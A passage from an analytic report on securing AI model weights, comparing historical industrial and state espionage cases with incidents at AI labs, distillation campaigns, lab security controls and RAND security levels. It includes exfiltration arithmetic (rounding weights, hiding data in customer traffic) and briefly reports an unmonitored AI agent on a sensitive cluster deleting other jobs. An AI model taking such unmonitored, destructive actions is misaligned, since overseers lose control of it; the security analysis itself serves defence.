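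The FBI investigated Zheng's trip and interviewed him that November. He agreed to cooperate in return for not being prosecuted, and the FBI began writing to Xu in his name. In January 2018 Xu asked for the fan's specifications and design process. GE supplied a two-page document with a warning label about proprietary information, which kept Xu interested. In February he asked for a list of the files on Zheng's work laptop, and later for the laptop itself.

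The FBI had to get Xu out of China to arrest him, so Zheng told Xu that he couldn't come to Nanjing and that GE was sending him to Europe that spring. Xu agreed to meet in Belgium and suggested a coffee shop where GE's other employees wouldn't see them. Belgian police arrested him on April 1, 2018. He was carrying blank memory cards, a card reader and $7,000 in envelopes. Someone remotely wiped one of his phones soon after the arrest, but the others held messages about his work against several companies.

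A jury convicted Xu in November 2021, and a year later a judge sentenced him to 20 years. The judge estimated the loss Xu intended at about $50 million, cautiously assuming that a Chinese engine would take 1 percent of GE's commercial engine business for one year. The appeals court upheld the sentence in 2024. Xu served less than seven years in all, because President Biden granted him clemency on November 22, 2024, as part of an exchange for three Americans held in China (Rumpf-Whitten and Heinrich (2024), in *US swaps prisoners with China, releasing 3 convicted spies*).

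GE contained this theft but did not prevent it. Xu told Zheng that the files he had already provided contained "pretty good stuff," so some training material probably reached China. As far as the trial showed, the fan's design did not. Better controls could have blocked the copying, but GE could not have lured a Chinese officer to Belgium and had him arrested there. GE also seems to have needed the FBI to tell it about the approach, since Zheng had kept it to himself.

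Xu also had targets other than GE. In 2013 one of his recruits planted malware on an employee's laptop at a French engine maker. Another, Ji Chaoqun, joined the US Army in 2016, hoping to gain citizenship and then a top-secret clearance. An undercover FBI agent caught him only after he had enlisted.

### Su Bin and the defense contractors

Defense contractors get more government help than almost any other firms, and their record is mixed. Lockheed Martin contained an intrusion in 2011, but Boeing lost much of the design of the C-17, a military cargo plane.

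Su Bin, a Chinese businessman living in Canada, worked in aviation and knew which files were valuable. From 2008 to 2014 he guided two hackers from the Chinese army. According to the Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government*, he told them which people and companies to target, translated what they stole, and helped write reports for the army's General Staff. The Washington Times (2016) reported from court documents that in 2009 the hackers took 630,000 C-17 files totaling 65 gigabytes. Segal's *After Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Hacking, What's Next* reports that the files included detailed drawings and measurements of the wings and fuselage. At one megabyte per second, sending them out would have taken about 18 hours.

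Su pleaded guilty in 2016 and got 46 months in prison and a $10,000 fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California, in *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Computer Systems*). He was arrested about five years after the C-17 files were stolen, so in this case the government punished one of the thieves but didn't protect the secret.

The group also went after data on the F-35. Suppliers, some of them tiny, hold much of that plane's data. In 2016 a hacker stole about 30 gigabytes of data on the F-35 and other military equipment from an Australian engineering firm with around 50 employees and one person running its IT. Australian officials disclosed the theft a year later and said some of the firm's systems still had their default passwords. They didn't establish whether a state was responsible.

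The stolen F-35 data was sensitive but, as far as the public record shows, mostly unclassified. American contractors keep classified work on separate networks that the government must approve, and the staff who use them need clearances. Everything else, including many drawings and test results, stays on ordinary company networks. Officials told The Wall Street Journal in 2009, when it reported the earlier F-35 theft, that the most sensitive material was on computers with no internet connection. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, told the Senate in 2013 that he was reasonably confident about the protection of classified material but not at all confident about the protection of unclassified material.

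### The rules for contractors in 2026

The Pentagon has tried to protect its sensitive unclassified data by contract. Firms that hold the data must meet 110 security requirements and report intrusions. For years, they declared their own compliance. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which began in 2019, was meant to make them prove it.

CMMC began appearing in contracts in November 2025, at first with self-assessments. From November 10, 2026, many firms would have needed an outside assessment to win a contract, but the Pentagon suspended that requirement on July 13. More than 100,000 companies needed an assessment, but only about 100 assessors were approved, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*. At two companies a week each, the assessors would have needed about ten years. Officials also feared that the cost, more than $7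 billion a year for smaller businesses, would drive firms out of defense work.

The underlying requirements still apply, and a firm that lies about meeting them can be sued for fraud under the False Claims Act, according to a law firm's summary (McGuireWoods, *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review*, 2026). By late October, a Pentagon task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes to the program (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026). In a summer survey, 78 percent of the contractors that responded said they were still working toward certification or already had it (MeriTalk, *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*). Redspin, which ran the survey, sells assessments, and the contractors that responded may be more committed to certification than most.

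Nobody has published a comparison of how often certified and uncertified firms lose data, so it's hard to say whether the program would have changed much. Its 110 requirements are mostly ordinary good practice, such as a second login check and prompt software updates. These would have helped the Australian firm a lot but would do less against the hackers Kaspersky faced. The program's third level, which adds controls aimed at state hackers and inspections by the government, was due in November 2027 and is now suspended too.

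### The secrets governments lost themselves

If government protection worked well, one would expect governments to keep their own most valuable secrets. They often haven't.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had Army guards, censored mail and a rule that workers should know only what their job required. Germany and Japan seem to have learned almost nothing useful about it. The Soviet Union, then an ally, had several spies inside. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team. In June 1945, weeks before the first test, he handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was nearly a copy of it, and historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two.

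Vetting failed with Fuchs because British security officers discounted a report that he was a communist, and the Americans relied on the British clearance. The need-to-know rule was also weakest at Los Alamos, where it mattered most, because J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, had insisted that its scientists be able to discuss the whole problem together. American codebreakers identified Fuchs only in 1949, by reading old Soviet cables. The same cables exposed Theodore Hall, another physicist at Los Alamos, but the government never charged him, partly because a trial would have revealed that it could read them.

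In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that belonged to the NSA. The agency reportedly warned Microsoft about the most dangerous one, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, a month before the group published the tool. In May, North Korean hackers used it in WannaCry, malware that hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It isn't publicly known how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. Around the time the leaks began, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had taken home about 50 terabytes of material over two decades. Prosecutors never charged him with giving it to anyone.

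The CIA's loss is the best documented, because a court case made part of the agency's internal review public. US Senator Ron Wyden (2020) published the excerpt with a letter about weak security in the intelligence agencies. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing CIA hacking tools under the name Vault 7. The CIA task force that wrote the review concluded that an employee had copied them in the spring of 2016. A jury later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison.

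The task force found mistakes much like those made at Nortel. Users shared administrator passwords. The CIA had no effective control over removable drives on the network, and old data stayed available to everyone indefinitely. The unit had concentrated on building tools and neglected to secure them. The network had passed its official certification and met every agency requirement at the time, which is a bad sign for programs like CMMC.

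Because the network had no user monitoring, the task force could only estimate that the employee took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks about a year after it happened. If the employee had given the files to a foreign state instead, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss."

The thief probably missed the folder that held the finished versions of all the tools. The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks didn't have it. WikiLeaks had published older versions when the folder contained newer ones. The folder was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to copy out. This evidence is indirect, but it is among the few public signs that a secret's size can protect it from an insider.

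### Does state protection work, then?

One reading of this record is that government protection works on isolated, classified systems and fails elsewhere. The contractors' losses fit this reading well. Hackers took the C-17 drawings and the F-35 suppliers' data from ordinary networks, and there is no public case of foreign hackers stealing data in bulk from a contractor's classified network over the internet.

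The other reading is that a government can't promise much protection, because even the most heavily guarded organizations in the world leak. Fuchs, Martin and Schulte all had authorized access, as did Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden. Classified networks have also been infected from outside. In 2008, malware on a USB drive spread through classified and unclassified US military networks, and the cleanup took about 14 months.

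I think both readings are mostly right, because they describe different thieves. Isolation and official inspection seem to make remote hacking much harder, while vetting does less to stop an employee who decides to steal. As an invented example, suppose that each year hackers have a 10 percent chance of getting a firm's secret and insiders have a 3 percent chance. The firm then has about a 49 percent chance of losing the secret within five years. If government protection cuts the hackers' chance to 1 percent but leaves the insiders' chance unchanged, the five-year figure falls to about 18 percent. Insiders would then account for most of the remaining risk, and a state that can't hack its way in will put more effort into recruiting them.

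A list of famous leakers makes vetting look worse than it is, because roughly four million Americans were eligible for access to classified information in the late 2010s and only a few are known to have leaked on this scale. On the other hand, a quiet theft from a classified network is about the least likely kind to become public, as the CIA's own admission suggests, so the clean record of those networks against hackers is weaker evidence of their security than it looks.

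Government-run systems can also lag behind good private ones. Wyden wrote in 2020 that, according to press reports, the intelligence agencies' top-secret network still didn't require a second login check. By then, Google had required all its employees to use security keys for about three years.

### What a firm gives up

Government help can bring government control. In general only US citizens can get a clearance, so a company that moves its most important work onto a classified network loses many of its foreign staff from that work, and the government decides which of the remaining staff may do it. A foreign-owned contractor may have to hand oversight of its classified business to American directors whom the Pentagon approves. Under a 1951 law, the government can also forbid an inventor to publish a patent application, and it has thousands of such orders in force.

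A government that helps a company defend itself may also exploit that company for spying. In February 2010 The Washington Post reported that Google was arranging for the NSA to help it analyze the Aurora attack. By 2013 the NSA was copying data from the links between Google's data centers. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make a formula with a suspected backdoor the default in one of its encryption products. RSA denied knowingly weakening any of its products. Customers in Germany or Brazil could still reasonably wonder whether these companies were working for them or for the U.S. government.

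The risk depends a lot on the kind of help. GE gave the FBI a two-page document and some cooperation, and went on running its business as before. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* mostly proposes similarly light help for AI companies, such as classified threat briefings and voluntary guidelines. But security at the level of a weapons program would require the government to approve a firm's buildings, networks and staff. A firm that depended on those approvals would find it hard to refuse the government anything else.

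## What has happened at AI labs so far?

There is little public evidence of attempts to steal from AI labs, and it begins in 2022. In most of the known incidents, the culprit or suspect already had some legitimate access. A jury has found in only one case that the thief meant to benefit a foreign government.

### Break-ins at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024 and reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a government.

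The hacker therefore got some of OpenAI's algorithmic insights but no weights. Nobody has published what the forum posts contained, so their value to a competitor is unknown. OpenAI believes that no state was involved, but it relied on its own investigation and never asked the FBI to check. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked there at the time, wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to keep its secrets from the Chinese government. OpenAI fired him in 2024 and said his warnings were not the reason.

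In 2024, a group that OpenAI suspected was based in China emailed the company's employees, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. The emails had an attachment containing malware that could take screenshots and steal data. OpenAI said its filters stopped the messages before they reached corporate inboxes. If that is right, OpenAI protected its secrets from a probable state attacker, though the attack was ordinary phishing.

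OpenAI did worse in a September 2026 test. Three researchers in India from Hacktron, a small security firm, broke into the company using Claude, a model made by its competitor Anthropic, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting program (Rao, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, 2026), so the break-in isn't counted as a theft. Getting into a company's systems is also much easier than reaching its model weights. Still, it took only three people, while RAND assumes 100 for an ordinary state operation.

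### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding was a software engineer at Google who worked on the systems that run its AI models. Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal cloud account. Google used software to detect employees sending files out, so he copied the contents into the Notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded those.

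The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. They contained no model weights, but they would help a company build the machines to train its own models.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and then founded another. He also applied to a talent program sponsored by the Shanghai government, writing that he wanted to help China build computing infrastructure on par with the international level. While he was in China, another employee scanned his badge at a Google office, making it look as if he was at work.

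In December 2023, Google noticed that one of its engineers, Linwei Ding, had uploaded company files from China. He said he had only wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. A few weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a startup's chief executive, and it then discovered that he had stolen far more files earlier. The first upload had been about a year and a half before.

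In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison. His lawyer had argued that the documents could not be trade secrets because thousands of Google employees could open them. The jury rejected this defense, but the argument is a fair criticism of Google's security. Google's BeyondCorp checks couldn't stop Ding because he was a real employee on a company laptop.

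AI labs have also accused former employees of taking secrets to competitors. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A state-backed competitor could get files the same way, though this case involved no foreign government.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder in one of its conference rooms. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of the television. OpenAI identified an engineer as the suspect, told the FBI and fired him. The FBI arrested him on October 9.

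ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) summarizes the criminal complaint. Security footage showed the engineer near the room, which he was not authorized to enter, about six times in September. The room had no camera until OpenAI added one, which filmed him going in and checking behind the television. He had also repeatedly used an office tool to ask about building addresses, meeting rooms and calendars. Before his arrest, he left a bag containing his wallet, identification and a second recorder in another room.

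The complaint doesn't explain what the engineer wanted to do with the recordings. He is a Saudi national, which led some people to suspect a foreign government, but he is charged with illegal eavesdropping, not economic espionage. He could have been working for a state, a competitor, a trader or himself. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

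A recorder in a meeting room is more useful for stealing research ideas than for stealing model weights, because people discuss ideas aloud. OpenAI believes the device was planted only a few days before it was found, so it may have recorded little, but how much it recorded is not public.

### Contractors and Mythos Preview

In April 2026 an outsider warned Anthropic that contractors were using its models without permission. The contractors worked for companies that Anthropic pays to label data and rate its models' answers. They had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a credential that lets a program send requests to a model.

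The key worked for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the model lacked the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors got no weights or customer data and didn't enter the company's main network.

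Anthropic contained the incident only after a stranger pointed it out. The contractors could query the model but not copy it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) thought the most likely way for them to misuse it would have been distillation, which means training another model on its answers.

The incident also showed how many outsiders a lab relies on. About 50,000 people had used Anthropic's platforms for rating answers, and vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got hired at one of its vendors. North Korea has put hundreds of workers into Western companies that do their own hiring, so a vendor with weak checks would not have been much of an obstacle.

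xAI made a simpler mistake. In May 2025 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that one of its employees had posted an API key on a public website. For about two months, anyone who found it could have used at least 60 of xAI's private models, including some apparently made for SpaceX and Tesla. A security company had alerted the employee at the start of those two months.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

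No theft of a closed frontier model's weights is publicly known, and none of the incidents above appears to have reached them.

| Incident | What the person or group got | Who noticed | Link to a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Files on AI chips and supercomputers | Google, about 18 months after it began | Jury found intent to benefit China's government |
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Details of its technology | Not disclosed | None, by OpenAI's account |
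| OpenAI phishing, 2024 | Nothing, by OpenAI's account | OpenAI | Suspected |
| Anthropic's contractors, 2026 | Use of Mythos Preview, no weights | An outsider | None alleged |
| OpenAI's conference room, 2026 | Unknown | OpenAI | Not in the charge |

Weights have leaked from companies that shared them. In February 2023 Meta released its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted a copy online for anyone to download. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Its chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it, and it was an old model. Neither case involved a break-in, and neither model was the best of its time, but the Mistral case shows that private weights can leak through a customer.

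The lack of a known theft is weaker evidence than it seems that none has happened. The intrusion at NXP became public nearly four years after it ended, and a thief who ran stolen weights privately would leave little for outsiders to notice. A theft from 2024 or 2025 could easily still be secret.

### Distillation, which needs no break-in

A company can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. It sends the model a large number of questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to answer the same way. Labs routinely use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor that does it without permission usually breaks the lab's terms of use, but needs only customer accounts.

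The competitor doesn't get the original model, and its copy is usually weaker, but the copy is cheap. At $25 per million tokens, a typical price for a leading model's output, a billion tokens cost $25,000, a tiny fraction of what it costs to train such a model.

In a joint advisory published in September, the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in millions of exchanges. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3.

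Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their services in China, so the companies allegedly went through middlemen. Some used resellers known as "transfer stations," which hide where a request comes from. Others bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. If a lab blocked one route, their software switched to another.

In February 2026 Anthropic said that three of the companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. By September, CyberScoop reported, Anthropic was accusing seven labs in China, including Xiaomi, which the agencies had not named.

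The accused side mostly defends distillation as normal. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had called it a standard technique in talks with the United States that July. DeepSeek's researchers told Nature in 2025 that they had not deliberately trained their R1 model on OpenAI's outputs. They said the web pages in their training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1 might have learned from those indirectly.

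The agencies' account of DeepSeek also has inconsistent dates. It lists models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, before most of the listed models. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, which may explain some of the entries, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in late September, after the stated period. The advisory doesn't include the underlying evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the inconsistency comes from careless drafting or a more serious mistake.

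On this evidence, the distillers are not state attackers either. The agencies claim that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, but not that it ordered them.

People also disagree about how much the campaigns helped. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A competitor needs to steal less if it can get more abilities through distillation.

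Labs have some defenses against others training models on their output. Anthropic shows users only a summary of Claude's reasoning, and it has a small model paraphrase some of what Claude writes between steps of a task. To test this, Anthropic trained models on the altered transcripts. These models gained clearly less skill at programming and hacking than they otherwise would have, but the results for biology were mixed. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's latest risk report, notes that Anthropic calls these defenses "not yet highly robust."

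The three agencies also advise labs to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Customers whom a lab wrongly suspects may get worse answers without knowing it.

Anthropic expects that as it blocks distillation through customer accounts, stealing the weights will become more attractive by comparison.

### What the labs say they do

Anthropic lists ten notable controls on its model weights in its August 2026 report, according to rud.is. The first edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), described the same ten in February. The table compares them with earlier cases.

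| Control | What it is meant to do | An earlier case it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Make copying several terabytes slow and easy to spot | Binance, where no comparable limit slowed the theft |
| Two-party approval | Require a second employee to approve access to weights | Bybit, where several people approved a false transaction |
| Software allowlisting | Let only approved programs run on employees' devices | Bit9, whose hackers approved their own malware |
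| Hardware security keys | Make fake login pages useless | Cloudflare in 2022 |
| Device authorization | Admit only company-managed devices to systems with weights | NXP, where hackers started with leaked passwords |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Stop anyone writing weights to outside storage | Micron, whose engineer used personal cloud storage |
| Hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts | Make a stolen session expire quickly | The Safe developer's stolen tokens |
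| Network segmentation | Keep an intruder in one part out of the others | DigiNotar, whose segments had too many exceptions |
| Central monitoring | Detect unusual activity | Cloudflare's automatic alert in 2023 |
| Network location rules | Reject commands from unapproved places, even with a valid credential | Microsoft's stolen key, which worked from anywhere |

Together, these measures counter most of the methods hackers used in the earlier thefts, but the list doesn't show how well Anthropic applies them. In August, Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. That keeps useful information from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from finding the weak points.

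Anthropic says its controls are aimed at criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop attackers working for a state who can chain new zero-days together, or sophisticated insiders. In February Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. According to the August report, no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can currently protect its weights against such attackers.

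Other disclosures in the same report suggest that Anthropic can be slow to notice its own mistakes. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block dangerous biology questions were off for everyone using the platforms where contractors rate answers. The setting that disabled the filters also turned off the logs that would have revealed the problem. The Next Web reports that Anthropic now thinks similar problems are more likely than it had believed.

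In another incident, an employee had an AI agent start other agents on a cluster of computers with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover these agents, and the company found out because one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have prevented this, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee on such clusters. These were accidents, and a spy on the same cluster would have tried not to damage anything.

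OpenAI has published less about how it protects its weights. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI kept some of its technology on offline computers, required fingerprint scans for some rooms, and blocked internet connections unless staff had approved them. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since hired from the CIA. Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, sits on its board. Its offices have turnstiles, closed-off "tented spaces" for sensitive projects, and separate zones for private and public meeting rooms.

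The recorder case tested some of these measures. They failed to keep an engineer out of a room he wasn't allowed to enter, but OpenAI found the device within days, much faster than Google caught Ding or TSMC caught its photographers.

Anthropic has also hired from US intelligence agencies, in its case to look for threats among its own employees. It told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that hostile states might pressure its existing employees. At Meta, the group working on the company's most advanced AI has a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

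Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's scale. The 2025 version recommended about SL2 for models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction, and about SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These are recommendations for future models, so they don't show how secure Google is now. xAI claimed in its 2025 framework that its security was enough to stop a motivated non-state thief. Like Anthropic, xAI made no such claim about governments.

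### The assessments of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates but not governments. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said neither fully meets SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs' spending on security did not match their own warnings about risk and that the government should require them to do more.

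Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters couldn't independently verify the Financial Times story.

The objection is reasonable but incomplete. Reviewers who can't see a company's systems have to rely on interviews and public documents, and they may miss defenses that the company keeps secret. They may equally miss weaknesses, so an outside review could rate the company's security too low or too high.

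Anthropic's own account points to a similar rating, though. Anthropic leaves state attackers out of scope, so it isn't claiming SL4. RAND meant SL3 to stop ordinary insiders, but Anthropic also excludes anyone who has, or can request, access to the systems that process its weights. If some of those people could take the weights, Anthropic would be a little below SL3, which would match what the Financial Times reported. The comparison is rough because Anthropic grades itself on a separate scale of AI Safety Levels (ASL), and its ASL-3 differs from RAND's SL3.

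Critics have also questioned whether Anthropic meets its own ASL-3 standard. In May 2025, about a week before announcing that its ASL-3 protections were in place, Anthropic changed its policy so that it no longer required protection against insiders with access to systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, pointed out that this weakened the standard just before the company had to meet it.

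Anthropic runs Claude on servers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. One version for US government users runs on Amazon's classified networks, where every user needs a security clearance. A critic argued in a public exchange that hundreds of people at these partners, including executives of companies that compete with Anthropic, might be able to access the weights. If Anthropic counts them all as sophisticated insiders, its standard does not cover theft by them.

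An Anthropic staff member replied that the standard does cover partners' employees who can touch the machines but have no authorized access to the weights. He believed Anthropic was meeting the standard, but added that the judgment wasn't his to make and that he didn't know every detail of how the company had checked its partners. The critic accepted that the number of people might be in the tens instead of the hundreds. They left the disagreement unresolved because neither had the facts about the partners needed to settle it.

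Such disputes have since become harder to settle from outside. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed specific controls that ASL-3 required. Anthropic found the lists too rigid and replaced them with general aims, such as being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights." An outsider could in principle show that the company lacked a listed control, but whether it is "highly protected" is much more open to argument.

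## What makes model weights easier or harder to protect than earlier secrets?

Most secrets in the earlier cases were small. A frontier model's weights take up a terabyte or more, so a thief working over a network has to move far more data, which gives the defender time to notice. Most other differences make weights harder to protect.

### Size

The table shows how long a thief would need to steal each of several secrets under a limit on outgoing data. Network speeds are in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits.

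| Secret | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document | 1 megabyte | Under a tenth of a second | 8 seconds |
| Westinghouse's files | 1.4 gigabytes | 2 minutes | 3 hours |
| Boeing's C-17 files | 65 gigabytes | An hour and a half | 6 days |
| A model's weights | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days |
| APT1's largest observed theft | 6.5 terabytes | 6 days | About 20 months |

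Transferring a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second and about 93 days at one megabit a second.

The 93 days needed to copy a terabyte at one megabit a second may not give a lab enough time to detect the theft. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median espionage intrusion went undetected for 122 days, long enough to take 1.3 terabytes at that rate. Intruders using the BRICKSTORM malware stayed for nearly 400 days. To make copying a terabyte take that long, a lab would have to limit outbound traffic to about a quarter of a megabit a second.

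The 93-day estimate also assumes that the thief can't shrink the file. Ordinary compression does little, because the numbers in a trained model look almost random, but a thief can round them. Engineers often store weights at 4 bits per number instead of 16 to make a model cheaper to run, with some loss of quality. Doing the same would cut the 93 days to about 23, but the thief would first have to round the weights on the victim's computers, where someone might notice.

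A network limit does not prevent physical theft. A fingernail-sized memory card can hold a terabyte, and at 100 megabytes a second it fills in under three hours.

The limit also has to cover all outgoing data, including the traffic to paying customers. Suppose a lab produces a trillion tokens a day. At about four bytes a token, that is four terabytes of text, more than the size of the weights. An intruder who could hide stolen data in 1 percent of that traffic could take a terabyte in 25 days. A lab therefore has to limit how much data each machine that holds weights can send, and check that the data consists of answers.

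The large size of model weights offers little protection unless a lab enforces a limit on how much data can leave its network. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal network that took more than a terabyte from a technology provider and, in another case, went from first access to bulk theft in a few hours.

### Copies on thousands of machines

A firm can keep a signing key in a single hardware security module, but each group of chips that answers customers' questions needs the whole model in its memory. If one copy takes up eight chips, a fleet of 100,000 chips holds 12,500 copies. Many copies sit in data centers that belong to other companies. Claude, for example, runs on Amazon, Google and Microsoft servers. In Cloud Hopper, hackers reached their targets through this kind of outside provider.

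Labs also copy weights for reasons other than answering customers' questions. RAND's 2024 study of weight security looked at five settings in which a lab has to protect them: training, research, internal use, the public service, and installations on a customer's own premises. Researchers may also want copies close at hand. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a group trying to make SL5 possible, said that some labs' researchers still kept weights on their laptops, though she expected that to become rarer.

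She also listed as an open question whether a lab could serve customers at all at SL5. If it couldn't, the lab would have to choose between selling its best model and fully protecting it. Lockheed never faced that choice with its aircraft designs, because it sells the aircraft and can keep most of the drawings.

Some newer chips can keep weights encrypted until they are inside the chip, so a data center's staff can't read them from memory. Security researchers have repeatedly broken similar protections on ordinary processors, so the encryption reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

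Weights have one advantage over older secrets in that a lab can list every machine that should have a copy and apply the same rules to all of them. DuPont had no such list for its pigment process, part of which was in a retired engineer's memory.

### Do thieves need know-how?

Thieves who stole a design have often had much more work to do before they could use it. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) examines China's attempt to match American stealth fighters. In 2007, 2009 and 2011, Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers and accessed about fifty terabytes of data, including the fighters' designs and blueprints. China also recruited former engineers from Western aerospace companies and obtained an F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia.

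China started developing its own stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s and put it into service in 2017. In 2018, Gilli and Gilli judged it still inferior to the American F-22 because it was easier to detect from the sides and rear and its engines were too weak. China had spent about $22 billion on engines for its combat aircraft from 2010 to 2015. Each J-20 cost only 14 to 20 percent less than an F-22.

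The first of their two reasons is that a thief needs factories and skills nearly as good as the victim's. The Soviet Union learned from an American spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but its milling machines weren't accurate enough to copy them. It later bought better machines illegally from Japanese and Norwegian companies.

The second reason is that much of the knowledge isn't in the documents. When the United States had to make a material for its own nuclear warheads again, relearning the process took ten years and more than $90 million, because the government had kept few records and most of the experts had left.

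Military technology used to be easier to copy. Imperial Germany matched Britain's Dreadnought battleship within three to five years, with much less access to its rival's technology than China has had. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, all of which have to work together.

One critic objected that China was ahead of every country but the United States in stealth. Gilli and Gilli replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that stealth had spread remarkably little, even though the science behind it dates from the 19th century. That seems right, but it doesn't tell us how far China would have got without the theft. China has also built hundreds of J-20s since then, so the need for know-how may have delayed it more than stopped it.

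*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) tries to estimate what would have happened without the theft in another case, East Germany. It uses a surviving database from the Stasi, East Germany's spy agency, which logged each piece of information that informants sent from the West. Glitz and Meyersson used the database's keywords to match 151,627 items to 16 sectors of the economy. They tested whether the productivity gap with West Germany narrowed more in sectors that received more information, allowing for each side's own research and how far behind the sector started.

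A sector might have received more information because the Stasi expected it to grow. To address this, an earlier version of the study, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017), also used only informants who were already active at the start of the period and, separately, cases in which an informant suddenly stopped reporting. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects. The paper also tested whether the stolen information seemed to affect the gap between West Germany and other developed countries, which it shouldn't have, and found no effect.

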